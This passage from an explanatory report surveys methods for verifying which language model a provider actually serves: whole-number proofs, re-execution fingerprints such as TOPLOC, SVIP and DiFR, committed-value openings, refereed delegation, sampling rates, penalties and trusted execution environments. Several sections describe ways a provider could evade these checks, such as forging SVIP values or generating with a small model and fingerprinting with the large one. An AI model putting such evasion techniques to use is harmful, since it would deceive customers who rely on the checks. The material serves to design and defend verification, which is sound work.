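All these systems prove computations in whole-number arithmetic, but companies normally serve models in floating-point formats, so the proof covers a slightly different model from the one served. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most probable next token as the 16-bit original at 86.3 per cent of positions in a set of Wikipedia texts, and its perplexity was 8.3 per cent higher. Solberg attributes about a third of that loss to storing the queries and keys, two sets of values used in attention, in 8 bits.

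Small differences add up over a long answer because one changed token alters everything that follows. Solberg reports that FlashProve's developers found that their whole-number model's most probable token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. If those differences were independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than one time in a thousand. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software matched FlashProve's model at every position. A company that served the usual model and tried to prove its answers afterwards would therefore fail even if it had been honest.

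FlashProve has an optional rule that also accepts tokens other than the most probable one. The rule would help an honest company pass more often but, like any tolerance, would also let a dishonest company have some choice between close answers.

A better solution is to serve the whole-number model, so that the customer receives the exact answer the proof covers. This need not lower quality much. Solberg's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the 16-bit originals on MMLU and within 1.7 on GSM8K. The lender could test such a version before adding it to the contract's list of permitted versions.

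Sable's whole-number model has no defined output if an intermediate value leaves its permitted range, so even an honest company can't produce a proof when that happens. If the weights are public, the lender can run the whole-number model itself to confirm that it did. Converting a model to whole numbers can also make it larger. ZK-DeepSeek takes up 2.5 terabytes, compared with 680 gigabytes for the original.

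### Errors in the circuit and the software

In cryptography, a circuit is the set of equations that a run has to satisfy. If an equation is missing, a false answer can have a valid proof. Models often divide, for example, but circuits only add and multiply. To prove that 17 ÷ 5 is 3 with remainder 2, the prover supplies both numbers and the circuit checks that 17 = 5 × 3 + 2. But if the circuit works modulo 101, 5 × 64 is also 17. Unless the circuit limits the size of the quotient, the prover can claim that 17 ÷ 5 is 64 with no remainder.

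Sum-check and commitments can't detect this kind of mistake. Solberg therefore gives every component explicit limits and proves that, within those limits, only one output satisfies the component's equations.

FlashProve's developers checked their protocol with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They released a slow verifier written in Lean and a fast one in C++, and both gave the same result on every test proof. But according to Help Net Security, Anthropic does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Someone still has to read the Lean statements and decide whether they express what the customer wants proved.

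Errors in the verifier are the most serious for the lender, because they can make it accept a false answer. A faulty prover would normally only produce proofs that fail, which hurts the company, but it could also reveal the weights by mishandling the random numbers that hide them. FlashProve's developers have not formally checked their prover.

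## Checking by running the computation again

The lender's model is open-weight, so the lender can also check the "decline" answer by running the model itself. The comparison has to tolerate small rounding differences between runs of the same model and still detect whether a cheaper model was used instead. The check should also take less computation than producing the answer did.

### One pass over a finished text

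A server runs the network once for each token it writes. Each run moves all the weights from the graphics processor's main memory to the small, fast memory next to its arithmetic units. For the lender's model, that is about 140 gigabytes per token. If the server handles no other request at the same time, a 300-token assessment moves about 42 terabytes, and the arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

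A checker already has all 300 tokens, so it can run them through the network in one pass, as the provers in the previous section do. This takes about as much arithmetic as generating the tokens, but the checker loads each weight only once and uses it for every position in the text.

Karvonen and colleagues report that this parallel pass, which engineers call prefill, often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a reasoning model trained on computers around the world, reports checks that run up to 100 times faster than the provider generates the text. The speedup depends heavily on how busy the provider is. A server that generates text for many customers at once can use the weights for all of them each time it loads them, which makes generation much less wasteful.

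The saving also depends on the length of the answer. If the company returns only the word "decline", it ran the network once, over the loan file, and the lender's check takes as much computation as the original run.

### Fingerprints of internal values

Most tokens come out the same whether a model runs at full or reduced precision, so the text is weak evidence of which was used. The numbers inside the network change with almost any alteration. A provider could send these numbers with each answer, but they take up a lot of space. The last layer alone of a 70-billion-parameter model produces 6.7 terabytes for 100,000 requests of 4,096 tokens each.

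Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, keep only the largest of these numbers. Small values are often what remains after two large numbers almost cancel, so they consist mostly of rounding error. In a test with 2,000 requests, honest runs agreed on the scale of 99.5 per cent of the 128 largest values, but on only 91.5 per cent of all 4,096. The method works as follows:

1. At every 32nd token, the provider takes the 128 largest values in the last hidden layer.
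2. It encodes their positions and sizes in 258 bytes and sends these with the answer.
3. The checker runs one pass over the finished text and finds its own 128 largest values at the same places.
4. The checker compares the two sets. A floating-point number has an exponent, which gives its scale, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits of the remaining values differ too much.

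The encoding saves space by leaving out the positions. Suppose the two largest values are 9 at position 2 and 4 at position 5. Modulo 11, the line 2x + 5 passes through both points, because it gives 9 at x = 2 and 15, which equals 4 modulo 11, at x = 5. The provider sends only the coefficients 2 and 5. A checker whose largest values are at positions 2 and 5 puts these positions into 2x + 5 and gets 9 and 4. If the checker's second-largest value is at position 3 instead, the line gives 0 there, which almost certainly doesn't match the checker's value.

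Honest runs differed in at most 28 exponents across two types of graphics processor and three versions of the attention software. Runs of a different model differed in at least 125. Ong and colleagues also added hidden instructions to the prompt, such as a short one to always praise tacos, which changed at least 67 exponents. They report no errors of either kind, but they set their thresholds after seeing the results for different processors and number formats, so the absence of errors in those tests is weak evidence. The tests with other models and prompts are more convincing because the gaps are wide.

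TOPLOC bases its claim to detect changes in precision on a comparison of 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. The margin between 16-bit and 8-bit runs was small, and the paper suggests that the method might separate them reliably only if both sides use the same hardware and attention software. Karvonen and colleagues found that a single threshold for all models failed to detect quantisation, but a classifier trained on TOPLOC's measurements for each model detected 4-bit weights from a few tokens.

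*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a check that doesn't require the customer to run the model. A platform that connects customers with providers trains two small networks in advance. The first compresses the model's last-layer values for a prompt into about 4 kilobytes, and the second uses these to predict a simple fact about the prompt, such as which words it contains. The provider returns the compressed values with its answer. The customer runs the second network on them and compares the prediction with the actual prompt. The networks were trained on values from only one model, so values from another model should give poor predictions.

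This simple form of the method is easy to cheat. A provider that knows which words are in the prompt can search for 4 kilobytes that produce the right prediction, without running any language model. This attack worked 99.9 per cent of the time. Sun and colleagues therefore have the platform give each customer a secret that changes the expected result. A provider could pose as a customer to learn about the secrets, so the platform has to replace them regularly. Sun and colleagues estimate that one round of training is enough for 80 to 120 million requests.

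In tests with five models of 13 to 70 billion parameters, the check wrongly flagged an honest provider on 3.49 per cent of requests on average and accepted a smaller substitute model on fewer than 3 per cent. The check took less than a hundredth of a second. But the compressed values cover only the prompt, so a provider could pass by running the right model once over the prompt and then generating the answer with a small model.

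Activation-DiFR, by Karvonen and colleagues, again has the checker re-run the model but compresses the values differently. Provider and checker use a shared seed to generate the same random directions, and each measures how far its internal values extend along them. Suppose the provider's values are (3, 1, 2) and the direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8). The provider sends 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4. An honest checker with slightly different rounding might have (3.01, 1, 1.99) and get 3.398. If the provider had used rougher weights and had (3.2, 0.9, 1.7), it would have sent 3.28, which is much further from the checker's 3.398. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that a modest number of random directions roughly preserves the distances between long lists of numbers.

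Activation-DiFR needed 0.31 bytes per token to detect an 8-bit cache in Llama 3.1 8B almost without error, and TOPLOC needed 0.63. When a Qwen model ran on one type of processor and the checker used another, the figures rose to 7.25 bytes for Activation-DiFR and 32 for TOPLOC.

Both methods leave the gap described in the first section, because neither shows what generated the text. A provider could still save money by generating the text with a small model and fingerprinting it with the large one, since Karvonen and colleagues' figures put running the large model over existing text at three to five times cheaper than generating with it. They argue that the provider would gain little, because it would have to run the right model over the text anyway.

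### Replaying the random choices

Token-DiFR, by the same researchers, closes this gap by also checking the sampler. It treats each difference between token totals, as described in the section on correct computation, as a penalty. The provider sends only its text, and the checker replays the sampling with the same seed.

In the loan example, suppose the seed yields the random numbers 0.1, 0.9 and −0.3, and the temperature is 1:

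| Token | Score | Random number | Total | Penalty if the provider claims it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| decline | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3 |
| approve | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0 |
| refer | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 2.4 − (−0.1) = 2.5 |

The right answer is "approve". An honest provider might return "decline", since fairly large rounding differences could close a gap of 0.3, but would almost never return "refer". If the sampling settings exclude the claimed token, the penalty is infinite, so the checker replaces it with a fixed maximum to keep one token from dominating the average.

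A second version of the score is based on how likely such a gap would be if rounding errors followed a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 0.08, one of the values Karvonen and colleagues tried, the penalty becomes about 9 for "decline" and about 490 for "refer". This version gives rare large errors more weight.

The checker averages the penalties over many tokens because even a badly altered model usually picks the right token. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B with a shared seed, more than 99 per cent of tokens matched. With 4-bit weights, 92 per cent still matched, and with the wrong seed, 76 per cent did. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, only 95 to 98 per cent of tokens matched in honest runs when the provider's hardware or software differed from the checker's.

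The table gives results for that Qwen model, the hardest of the three tested. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen batch from an altered run gets a higher penalty than one from an honest run, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column uses the same scale but includes only thresholds at which fewer than 1 per cent of honest batches raise an alarm.

| Alteration | Method | Tokens | AUC | AUC with under 1% false alarms |
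|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | Token-DiFR | 100 | 0.9776 | 0.7915 |
| 4-bit weights | Token-DiFR | 300 | 0.9993 | 0.9768 |
| 4-bit weights | Activation-DiFR | 2 | 0.9997 | 0.9854 |
| 8-bit cache | Token-DiFR | 1,000 | 0.9786 | 0.7177 |
| 8-bit cache | Token-DiFR | 10,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 8-bit cache | Activation-DiFR | 16 | 1.0000 | 0.9984 |
| Temperature 1.1 for 1.0 | Token-DiFR | 10,000 | 0.7688 | 0.4975 |
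| Wrong seed | Token-DiFR | 100 | 0.9999 | 0.9976 |
| Wrong seed | Activation-DiFR | 16 | 0.8669 | 0.5060 |

The last column is the better guide. Activation-DiFR ignores sampling, so a wrong seed can't affect it, yet its ordinary AUC for wrong seeds is 0.87. Karvonen and colleagues explain that their honest runs came from several hardware set-ups and each altered run from only one, so a classifier can partly separate them by hardware. The effect disappears at low false-alarm rates.

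The poor result for temperature is also due to mixed hardware, since Token-DiFR detects temperature changes when both sides use the same set-up. Even on mixed hardware, a score that counted only the most extreme penalties perfectly detected the simulated sampling bug described earlier when given 10,000 tokens.

The seed also helps a checker catch a provider that hides a 4-bit copy of the model by lowering the temperature. Without the seed, a checker can still measure how improbable the text is, on average, under the right model. A 4-bit copy writes slightly more improbable text, but a lower temperature can offset this. In the experiments, a temperature of about 0.89 brought the average back to normal and left this test close to guessing. Token-DiFR still detected the copy, because lowering the temperature doesn't make the tokens match the seed.

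Few commercial services let customers set a seed and replay the sampling. At temperature zero they don't need one, since the model should always pick the token with the highest score. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this setting to test five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's resembled those of an 8-bit copy, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest service could pass such a test by running the right model only when a customer asks for temperature zero.

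Many providers also speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. Token-DiFR as tested doesn't cover this. Karvonen and colleagues propose that the provider record whether it accepted, replaced or added each token, so the checker can rerun both models, but they have not tested the idea.

### Opening a few committed values

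All of these re-execution checks require the checker to run the whole model. Anchuri and colleagues let it recompute only a tiny part, which an ordinary computer can do:

1. After training, someone the verifier trusts publishes a commitment to the correct weights.
2. The provider runs the model, commits to every internal value with a Merkle tree and sends the root along with the answer.
3. The verifier picks a random unit in the output layer, then a random unit among those that feed into it, and so on back to the input.
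4. For each unit on this path, the provider opens its value, the values that feed into it and the weights that connect them.
5. The verifier recomputes every unit on the path and compares.

The path matters because different models behave similarly in their early layers. If the verifier tested single units from anywhere in the network, many of them would be in those layers and would pass even if the prover had run a different model.

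The tiny network from the section on proof of model shows how the check works and where it is weak. Its hidden units are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂), and its output is 2h₁ + 5h₂. For the input (1, 1), h₁ is 3, h₂ is 2 and the output is 16. Suppose the provider wants to claim 21. It commits to h₂ = 3, which makes the output consistent, since 2 × 3 + 5 × 3 = 21. If the verifier checks a path through h₂, it computes ReLU(3 − 1) = 2 and detects the false value, but if it checks a path through h₁, all the values match.

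The provider escapes detection half the time here because the layer has two units. In a layer with 4,096 units, a single path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of catching one altered value, and the verifier would need about 12,300 paths for a 95 per cent chance of catching it. Anchuri and colleagues state this limit and leave protection against arbitrary cheating on language models as an open problem.

Their evidence is much stronger for the case where a provider runs a different model, because values then differ throughout the network. They compared the chat version of Llama 2 7B with the base version it was made from, and the average difference grew from 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last. They also tried to forge internal values by optimisation, and in about 3.5 million tested paths the closest forgery was still off by 0.373. However, such attacks alter values throughout the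 network, so their failure is weak evidence about a provider that changes only one value.

The method's main advantage is speed. On the same machine, committing to a run of Llama 2 7B took 5.8 milliseconds, while generating a proof with zkLLM took 388 seconds. Checking took 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM. However, the method's proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes, and it reveals the opened weights.

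Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, make the openings faster to check. They commit with polynomials in several variables, which follow the arrangement of the values by layer and position, instead of putting them in one long list. With about 17 million committed values, checking an opening took 12 milliseconds, compared with 17 seconds for a Merkle tree with the same 64 branches at every node. A Merkle tree with two branches at every node would need far fewer hashes. For Llama 2, they report that the scheme adds 0.97 per cent to the provider's running time and that the customer's check takes 0.12 per cent of the time of a run.

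Baser and colleagues' scheme also chooses which layers to test by estimating which matter most to the output. They report up to 48 per cent more robustness against tailored attacks than the best earlier method. An opening proves only that the provider committed to a value. They say the chance of missing a wrong answer still depends on which values the verifier asks for, and their commitments need a trusted party to generate the public parameters.

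### Disputes between two providers

In refereed delegation, two providers run the same request, and a referee settles any disagreement by checking one small step. Suppose the run has eight steps, and each provider has committed to a hash of the computation's state after each one. They agree on the input but disagree on the output. The referee compares their hashes at step 4. The hashes match, so the dispute lies in the second half. The hashes differ at step 6 but match at step 5, so the providers first disagree at step 6. The referee runs that step from the state they agreed on after step 5 and sees which provider has the right result.

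Each question halves the range, so a run of a million steps takes 20 questions. Anchuri and colleagues note that blockchain systems such as Arbitrum already settle disputes this way. They say *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) first proposed the method for large AI models, but without experimental support.

In opML, a provider posts its answer on a blockchain, and the answer stands unless somebody challenges it within a set period. A challenger runs the model too. If the results differ, the provider and challenger search for the disputed operation in the network, then for the disputed machine instruction within that operation. A single instruction is small enough for the blockchain to execute. *Verde* uses the same kind of search for training, where a referee first finds the disputed training step and then the disputed operation within it.

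The search assumes that honest parties get identical bits. If two honest providers used different processors, rounding differences would change their hashes, and the referee would rule against one of them. *Verde* therefore includes reproducible operators, which are versions of matrix multiplication and other operations that add numbers in the same order on every processor. opML uses whole-number arithmetic or floating-point arithmetic done in software, both of which give the same result everywhere. Neither method lets a provider defend answers it has already given customers using its usual fast software.

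Both methods need at least one honest party. Sun and colleagues point out that one owner may control several providers, or separate providers may coordinate, and then their wrong answers will agree. Paying two providers also doubles the cost of every request. opML avoids that cost by letting anyone check when they choose, but challengers need a reason to check. They win nothing if providers never cheat, so they may stop checking.

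The lender would also have to wait until the challenge period ended before treating the answer as settled, though it could tell the applicant "decline" at once.

### How many answers to check

A customer rarely needs to check everything. Suppose a provider cheats on a fraction r of requests, and a check detects a false answer with probability d. A randomly chosen request exposes the provider with probability rd and fails to do so with probability 1 − rd. If the customer checks k requests independently, all of them fail to expose the provider with probability (1 − rd)ᵏ. The chance of catching it is therefore:

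1 − (1 − rd)ᵏ

With r = 0.05, d = 0.99 and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.9505¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 per cent. The table keeps d at 0.99 and varies r and k.

| Share of requests with cheating | 20 checks | 100 checks | 500 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 39% | 95% |

To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a cheating provider, the customer needs about 3/(rd) checks, where r is the share of requests the provider cheats on and d is the share of bad answers the test catches. This number doesn't depend on how many requests the customer sends in total. In the example from Guo and colleagues, the provider cheats on a tenth of requests and the weak test catches 1 per cent of bad answers, so the customer needs about 3,000 checks.

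The formula assumes that the provider can't tell which requests the customer will check. If the customer checks only at temperature zero, a provider can cheat on all other requests, where r is zero. The formula also assumes that cheating can be detected by checking a single answer. Token-DiFR needs thousands of tokens to detect an 8-bit cache, so d is small for that kind of cheating in a 300-token answer.

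SVIP also flags honest providers on 3.49 per cent of requests, so an honest provider has a 97 per cent chance of at least one flag in 100 checks. The customer therefore has to count flags rather than treat one as proof of substitution. In 100 checks, an honest provider would average about 3.5 flags, and one that substitutes a smaller model on 5 per cent of requests would average about 8. These averages are too close to tell the two apart with confidence. Sun and colleagues show that 30 requests are enough to make errors extremely rare, but they compare a provider that always uses the right model with one that never does.

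### When penalties make honesty pay

In the network that *INTELLECT-2* describes, strangers provide the computers that generate text for training, and the project rewards valid batches and penalises invalid ones. *INTELLECT-2* argues that these providers will be honest on every batch because they don't know which ones the project will check.

Whether they will depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose the project checks a share q of answers, and a provider saves s each time it cheats. The expected penalty for one false answer is qdP, where P is the amount it loses if caught. Cheating stops paying when:

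P > s / (qd)

If the project checks 1 per cent of answers and d is 0.99, P has to be about 101 times the saving. Cheating on an ordinary answer might save a tenth of a cent, so a penalty of just over 10 cents would be enough. The project must also be able to collect the penalty. A provider that can leave and come back under another name has little to lose unless it has paid a deposit. Anchuri and colleagues suggest that customers could instead pay only for answers that pass a check.

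The calculation changes when a single answer is valuable. If an applicant offers the company 10,000 dollars to turn one "decline" into "approve", the penalty at the same rate of checking would have to exceed a million dollars. More random checking hardly helps either. If the lender checks 100 of 100,000 decisions, it has a one in a thousand chance of picking the false one.

Large penalties also require false alarms to be extremely rare. If the penalty were a million dollars, 1 per cent of answers were checked and the check had SVIP's false-alarm rate, an honest provider would lose an average of about 350 dollars per answer. Customers might also cause false alarms on purpose. Ong and colleagues warn that someone could search for prompts that make rounding errors grow unusually fast, so that honest runs fail the check.

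For important decisions, the lender should check every answer, or at least every contested one. If the company has to keep the prompt, the seed and a commitment for each decision, the lender can choose which ones to re-run months later, and choosing those that applicants complain about is better than choosing at random. Re-running one decision takes a single pass, which costs little compared with a wrong loan.

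### Re-running a model whose weights are secret

Customers of a closed model can't use any of these checks directly. TOPLOC and both DiFR methods need the weights, and the method of Anchuri and colleagues reveals some of them with every opened path. SVIP's customers don't need the weights, but the platform needs them to train its two networks. In a dispute, both providers need the full model, and the referee sees the part that the disputed step uses.

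The developer can still re-run its own model. Karvonen and colleagues propose that providers use Token-DiFR on their own traffic, where it could find faults like the sampling bugs at Anthropic in 2025. A developer that lets other companies host its closed model could check their answers the same way. A regulator or hired auditor could re-run answers too, if the developer gave it the weights or a supervised machine that holds them. Customers would then have to trust the auditor's verdict.

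The check can also run on the provider's premises, inside a protected part of a processor that the provider can't alter or read. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides a model's layers into blocks. For every request, the provider records the values that enter and leave each block, together with their hashes. The customer then picks a block, and the protected hardware loads its weights and recomputes it. For an 80-layer model in blocks of ten, this takes about an eighth of the work of a full run. According to the paper, any substitution or fabrication will produce mismatches. Checking one random block would catch a substituted model, because every block would change, but it would miss tampering with only one of the eight blocks seven times in eight.

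Guo and colleagues re-run the whole model instead. Their service answers customers with vLLM on graphics processors. A protected environment based on Intel TDX repeats selected requests in 32-bit arithmetic with separate software. The auditor measures the distances between the two sets of token scores and compares them with those expected from an honest service. They tested this on heavy quantisation and on substitutions such as Llama 3 8B for Llama 3 70B. The customer never sees the weights but needs evidence that the protected environment loaded the right model and checking program.

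## Hardware that reports what it is running

Guo and colleagues re-run answers inside a protected part of the provider's processor, so the customer needs to know which program and weights are loaded there. The processor can provide evidence of this by hashing the software it starts and signing the hashes with a key from its manufacturer. If a company runs its whole service this way, the customer can identify the software behind every answer without anyone having to repeat the run or prove the arithmetic.

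A trusted execution environment (TEE), or secure enclave, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), even the operating system can't read a TEE's memory, debugging tools don't work inside it, and it can produce signed proof of the code it is running. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate an entire virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE separates whoever runs the chip (the hosting company, in the loan example) from whoever secures it (the chip maker) and whoever controls the data (the lender).

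### From the chip's key to the loan file

Tinfoil, a company that hosts open-weight models in TEEs, documents the whole process for its own service. On an AMD processor, it works roughly as follows:

1. AMD builds a secret into each processor, from which the chip derives a signing key, and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When a protected virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its firmware, which is the first code to run. It also hashes the core of the operating system and a short line of settings, which contains the hash of Tinfoil's configuration file.
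3. The virtual machine checks that each graphics processor is in its own protected mode, and shuts down if one is not.
4. The virtual machine creates a pair of keys for encrypted connections. The private key never leaves its memory.
5. The processor signs a report containing the hashes, called measurements, and the public key for connections.
6. The lender's software follows the certificates from the report's signature up to AMD's root certificate, a copy of which comes with the software.
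7. It compares the measurements with the expected values for that release.
8. It opens an encrypted connection, checks that the server uses the public key in the report, and only then sends the loan file.

Step 8 prevents the company from copying a genuine report to an ordinary server and presenting it from there. That server wouldn't have the private key, so the connection would fail the check.

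Many systems combine the hashes from step 2 into a chain. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design with a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that does this. With H for the hash function, the chain has this form:

- m₁ = H(0‖H(firmware))
- m₂ = H(m₁‖H(operating system))
- m₃ = H(m₂‖H(settings))

The machine hashes each piece of software before running it, so if someone has tampered with the operating system, m₂ is already wrong by the time the altered version starts. The altered version can only add further links to the chain, and nobody knows a practical way to find a link that would restore the expected value.

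The lender also needs a trustworthy source for the expected values. Tinfoil keeps its configuration files in a public code repository. For each release, an automated process on GitHub calculates the measurements and enters them in Sigstore, a public log from which nobody can delete entries. Tinfoil could still publish a bad release, but there would be a permanent record of it.

### Including the graphics processor

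Most of a language model's arithmetic runs on graphics processors. If the TEE covered only the main processor, the company could pass attestation and then read the loan file or replace the weights in transit to the graphics processor.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two solutions. An accelerator (a graphics processor or other chip designed for neural networks) can have its own TEE, as Nvidia's H100 does. The accelerator then decrypts the data only in its private memory and turns off its debugging features. Alternatively, the operator can attach an ordinary accelerator to the main processor's TEE and block other programs from using the accelerator. The data then crosses the connection unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that this approach is "not airtight".

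*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that in Nvidia's protected mode, the hardware encrypts data and commands sent between the main processor and the graphics processor, and traffic between graphics processors. A complete check needs a report from Intel or AMD about the virtual machine and one from Nvidia about each graphics processor. In Tinfoil's service, the virtual machine checks Nvidia's report. The lender can rely on the result because the main processor also measured the program that does the checking.

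### Weight files for proof of model

The measurements at start-up don't cover the weights, because the server reads them from disk afterwards. Tinfoil (2026) solves this with a tool called Modelwrap:

1. Modelwrap downloads a specific version of a model from Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish their weights. It checks the files against the site's checksums and packs them into a read-only disk image.
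2. It divides the image into blocks of 4 kilobytes and builds a Merkle tree over them.
3. Tinfoil includes the root of the tree in the settings that the processor measures at start-up.
4. Whenever the server reads a block, a part of Linux called dm-verity checks it against the root. If the block doesn't match, the server gets an error instead of the data.

The attestation therefore establishes that the machine can't read any block of the weight image that differs from the published version. Tinfoil considered checking a signature on the files before loading them, but software running beneath the virtual machine could change the disk between the check and the read.

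The tree adds about 0.8 per cent to the model's size, because each block of 4,096 bytes needs a 32-byte hash and 128 hashes fit in one block of the next level. For the lender's 140-gigabyte model, that is about 1.1 gigabytes in four levels. In Tinfoil's own tests, preparing the 554-gigabyte image of Kimi K2 took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. The checks made loading from a fast disk take about 80 per cent longer, but they don't slow the model down once it is in the graphics processor's memory.

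If the weights are published, anyone can repeat the first two steps and compare the roots. The image also contains the model's configuration files, so the broken and repaired packages of Kimi K2 that vLLM's users encountered would have different roots. If the weights are private, the root works like a commitment and shows only that the model hasn't changed. An owner who wants to hide the weights from Tinfoil can encrypt the image and send the key only to a TEE that has passed attestation.

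Requests to Tinfoil's public API first reach a router in a separate TEE. The router contains a fixed list that links each model name to a code repository, and changing the list would change the router's measurement. However, the router accepts whatever release of a model is the latest in its repository. If Tinfoil published a release with different weights, a customer who checked only the router would not detect the change. The router reports which release and measurement it has accepted for each model, so a lender whose contract specifies one version should also check that they match that version.

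### Serving code that others can rebuild

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is correct. Software that rounded the weights to four bits after loading them, or that returned "decline" without running the model, would also have a measurement, and the chip would sign it. For proof of computation, somebody has to read the source code and confirm that the measured program was built from it.

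Pattern Labs and Anthropic give three ways to do the second part. The most direct is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. The lender, or an expert it hires, builds the program and compares hashes. Every stage, including packaging, has to be reproducible, because even a different date stored in the file would change the hash. Tinfoil says its virtual machine image meets this standard. If a build isn't reproducible, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with the source, or a trusted outsider can build and check the program that everyone uses. If the company alone controls the build, the lender can't be sure the company added nothing to the published source.

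When outsiders have checked the code, attestation has an advantage over cryptographic proofs and re-execution because it covers ordinary floating-point software as the company runs it, including batching and sampling. It also prevents a provider from writing its own text and running the right model over it, as long as the checked program doesn't allow this.

Bugs are harder to exclude. A server with the compiler fault that affected Anthropic in 2025 could have passed attestation while dropping the most probable token. If engineers discover a flaw in a release, that release will still pass until customers remove its measurements from their lists of accepted values. Few lenders could audit a serving program as large as vLLM themselves, so most would depend on other people's audits.

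### A signing key for proof of result

The encrypted connection ends inside the TEE, so the lender knows that nobody outside it changed the request or the answer on the way. If a server between the lender and the TEE has to handle logins or billing, Tinfoil can encrypt the contents of each message with a key from the attestation report so that the server can't read them.

The lender can't use the connection to convince anyone else, though, because both ends of an encrypted connection share the same session key, so the lender could have made up the record of an answer. To provide evidence for a court, the TEE can create a separate signing key at start-up and include the public half in the attestation report. It then signs a hash of the request and the answer together. The lender keeps the signature, the report and the certificates as a receipt. Because the private key is inside the TEE, the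 company can't sign answers of its own choosing unless the measured program allows it or somebody breaks the hardware.

### Private prompts and proven models

A company can use a TEE to keep prompts private without proving which model it runs. For privacy, the customer needs evidence about where the prompt can go, but doesn't need to know whether a large or a small model reads it.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to protect privacy when a task needs a larger model than an iPhone can run. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company records measurements of all its PCC server software in a public log, and the phone encrypts each request only for servers whose measurements match the log. The servers have no remote command line or general-purpose logging, so Apple's engineers have no ordinary way to read a request. Apple promised to publish each software image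 within 90 days of its log entry, so phones may use a release before any outsider has inspected it. The tools in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* let researchers start a release on a Mac, check that the log is consistent and run demonstration models.

Apple gives model files on its servers the same protection against tampering as the operating system, but the list of what it will publish covers code and doesn't include hashes of the weights. A user can therefore confirm that logged software handled a request but can't identify the weights that produced the answer.

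The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic protects the weights as well as the prompts. The weights stay encrypted until a TEE asks a key server for the key and sends its attestation report. If the report names approved software, the key server encrypts the key so that only that TEE can read it. Here the model's owner checks the attestation to make sure that nobody steals the weights. The paper recommends writing the program that loads the weights in a general way, so that it works with many models. Its measurement alone would therefore not tell a customer which of those models it had loaded. A hash of the weights in the report, as in Modelwrap, would supply the missing evidence. (TEEs can also let an outsider test secret weights, and Tinfoil has helped to build such a system for auditors.)

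Anthropic's experimental version separates secrecy from correctness even further. In 2025, not all accelerators fully supported TEEs, so Anthropic put a small loader in a protected virtual machine. The loader decrypts data, passes it to the accelerator and runs only programs signed by a server that requires several engineers to review the code. Most of the serving software stays outside the virtual machine, where engineers can change it often without putting secrets at risk. That software still sends instructions to the loader, so it could presumably affect the answer. Anthropic relied on its cloud providers for physical security. It said the work was at an early stage and that it was too soon to forecast features for customers.

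In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says these servers combine Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia graphics processors and Google's Titan security chip, and that the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that Apple and Google developed open-source software for the layer beneath the protected virtual machines, so that outsiders can inspect that layer too. Apple still decides which software its devices accept, and the system is still meant to protect privacy.

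### What the protection costs

Early tests on Nvidia's Hopper graphics processors found that confidential computing reduced performance only slightly. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, measured a loss of less than 7 per cent for most typical requests and almost none for large models and long texts. They traced the loss mainly to moving data between the main processor and the graphics processor. Chrapek (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found a loss of 4 to 8 per cent on the H100, which also shrank as inputs and batches grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200.

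*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports larger performance losses on a server rented from Google. The table gives its figures and those of Asad and Grunseid for Nvidia's newer B200. Throughput is the number of tokens the server produces per second.

| Test | Hardware | Workload | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Intel TDX | Mistral 7B, 10 requests per second | 15.0% less throughput; first token 21.8% later |
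| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Intel TDX | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% less throughput; first token 27.8% later |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Intel TDX | SGLang as shipped, without CUDA graphs | 35–39% |
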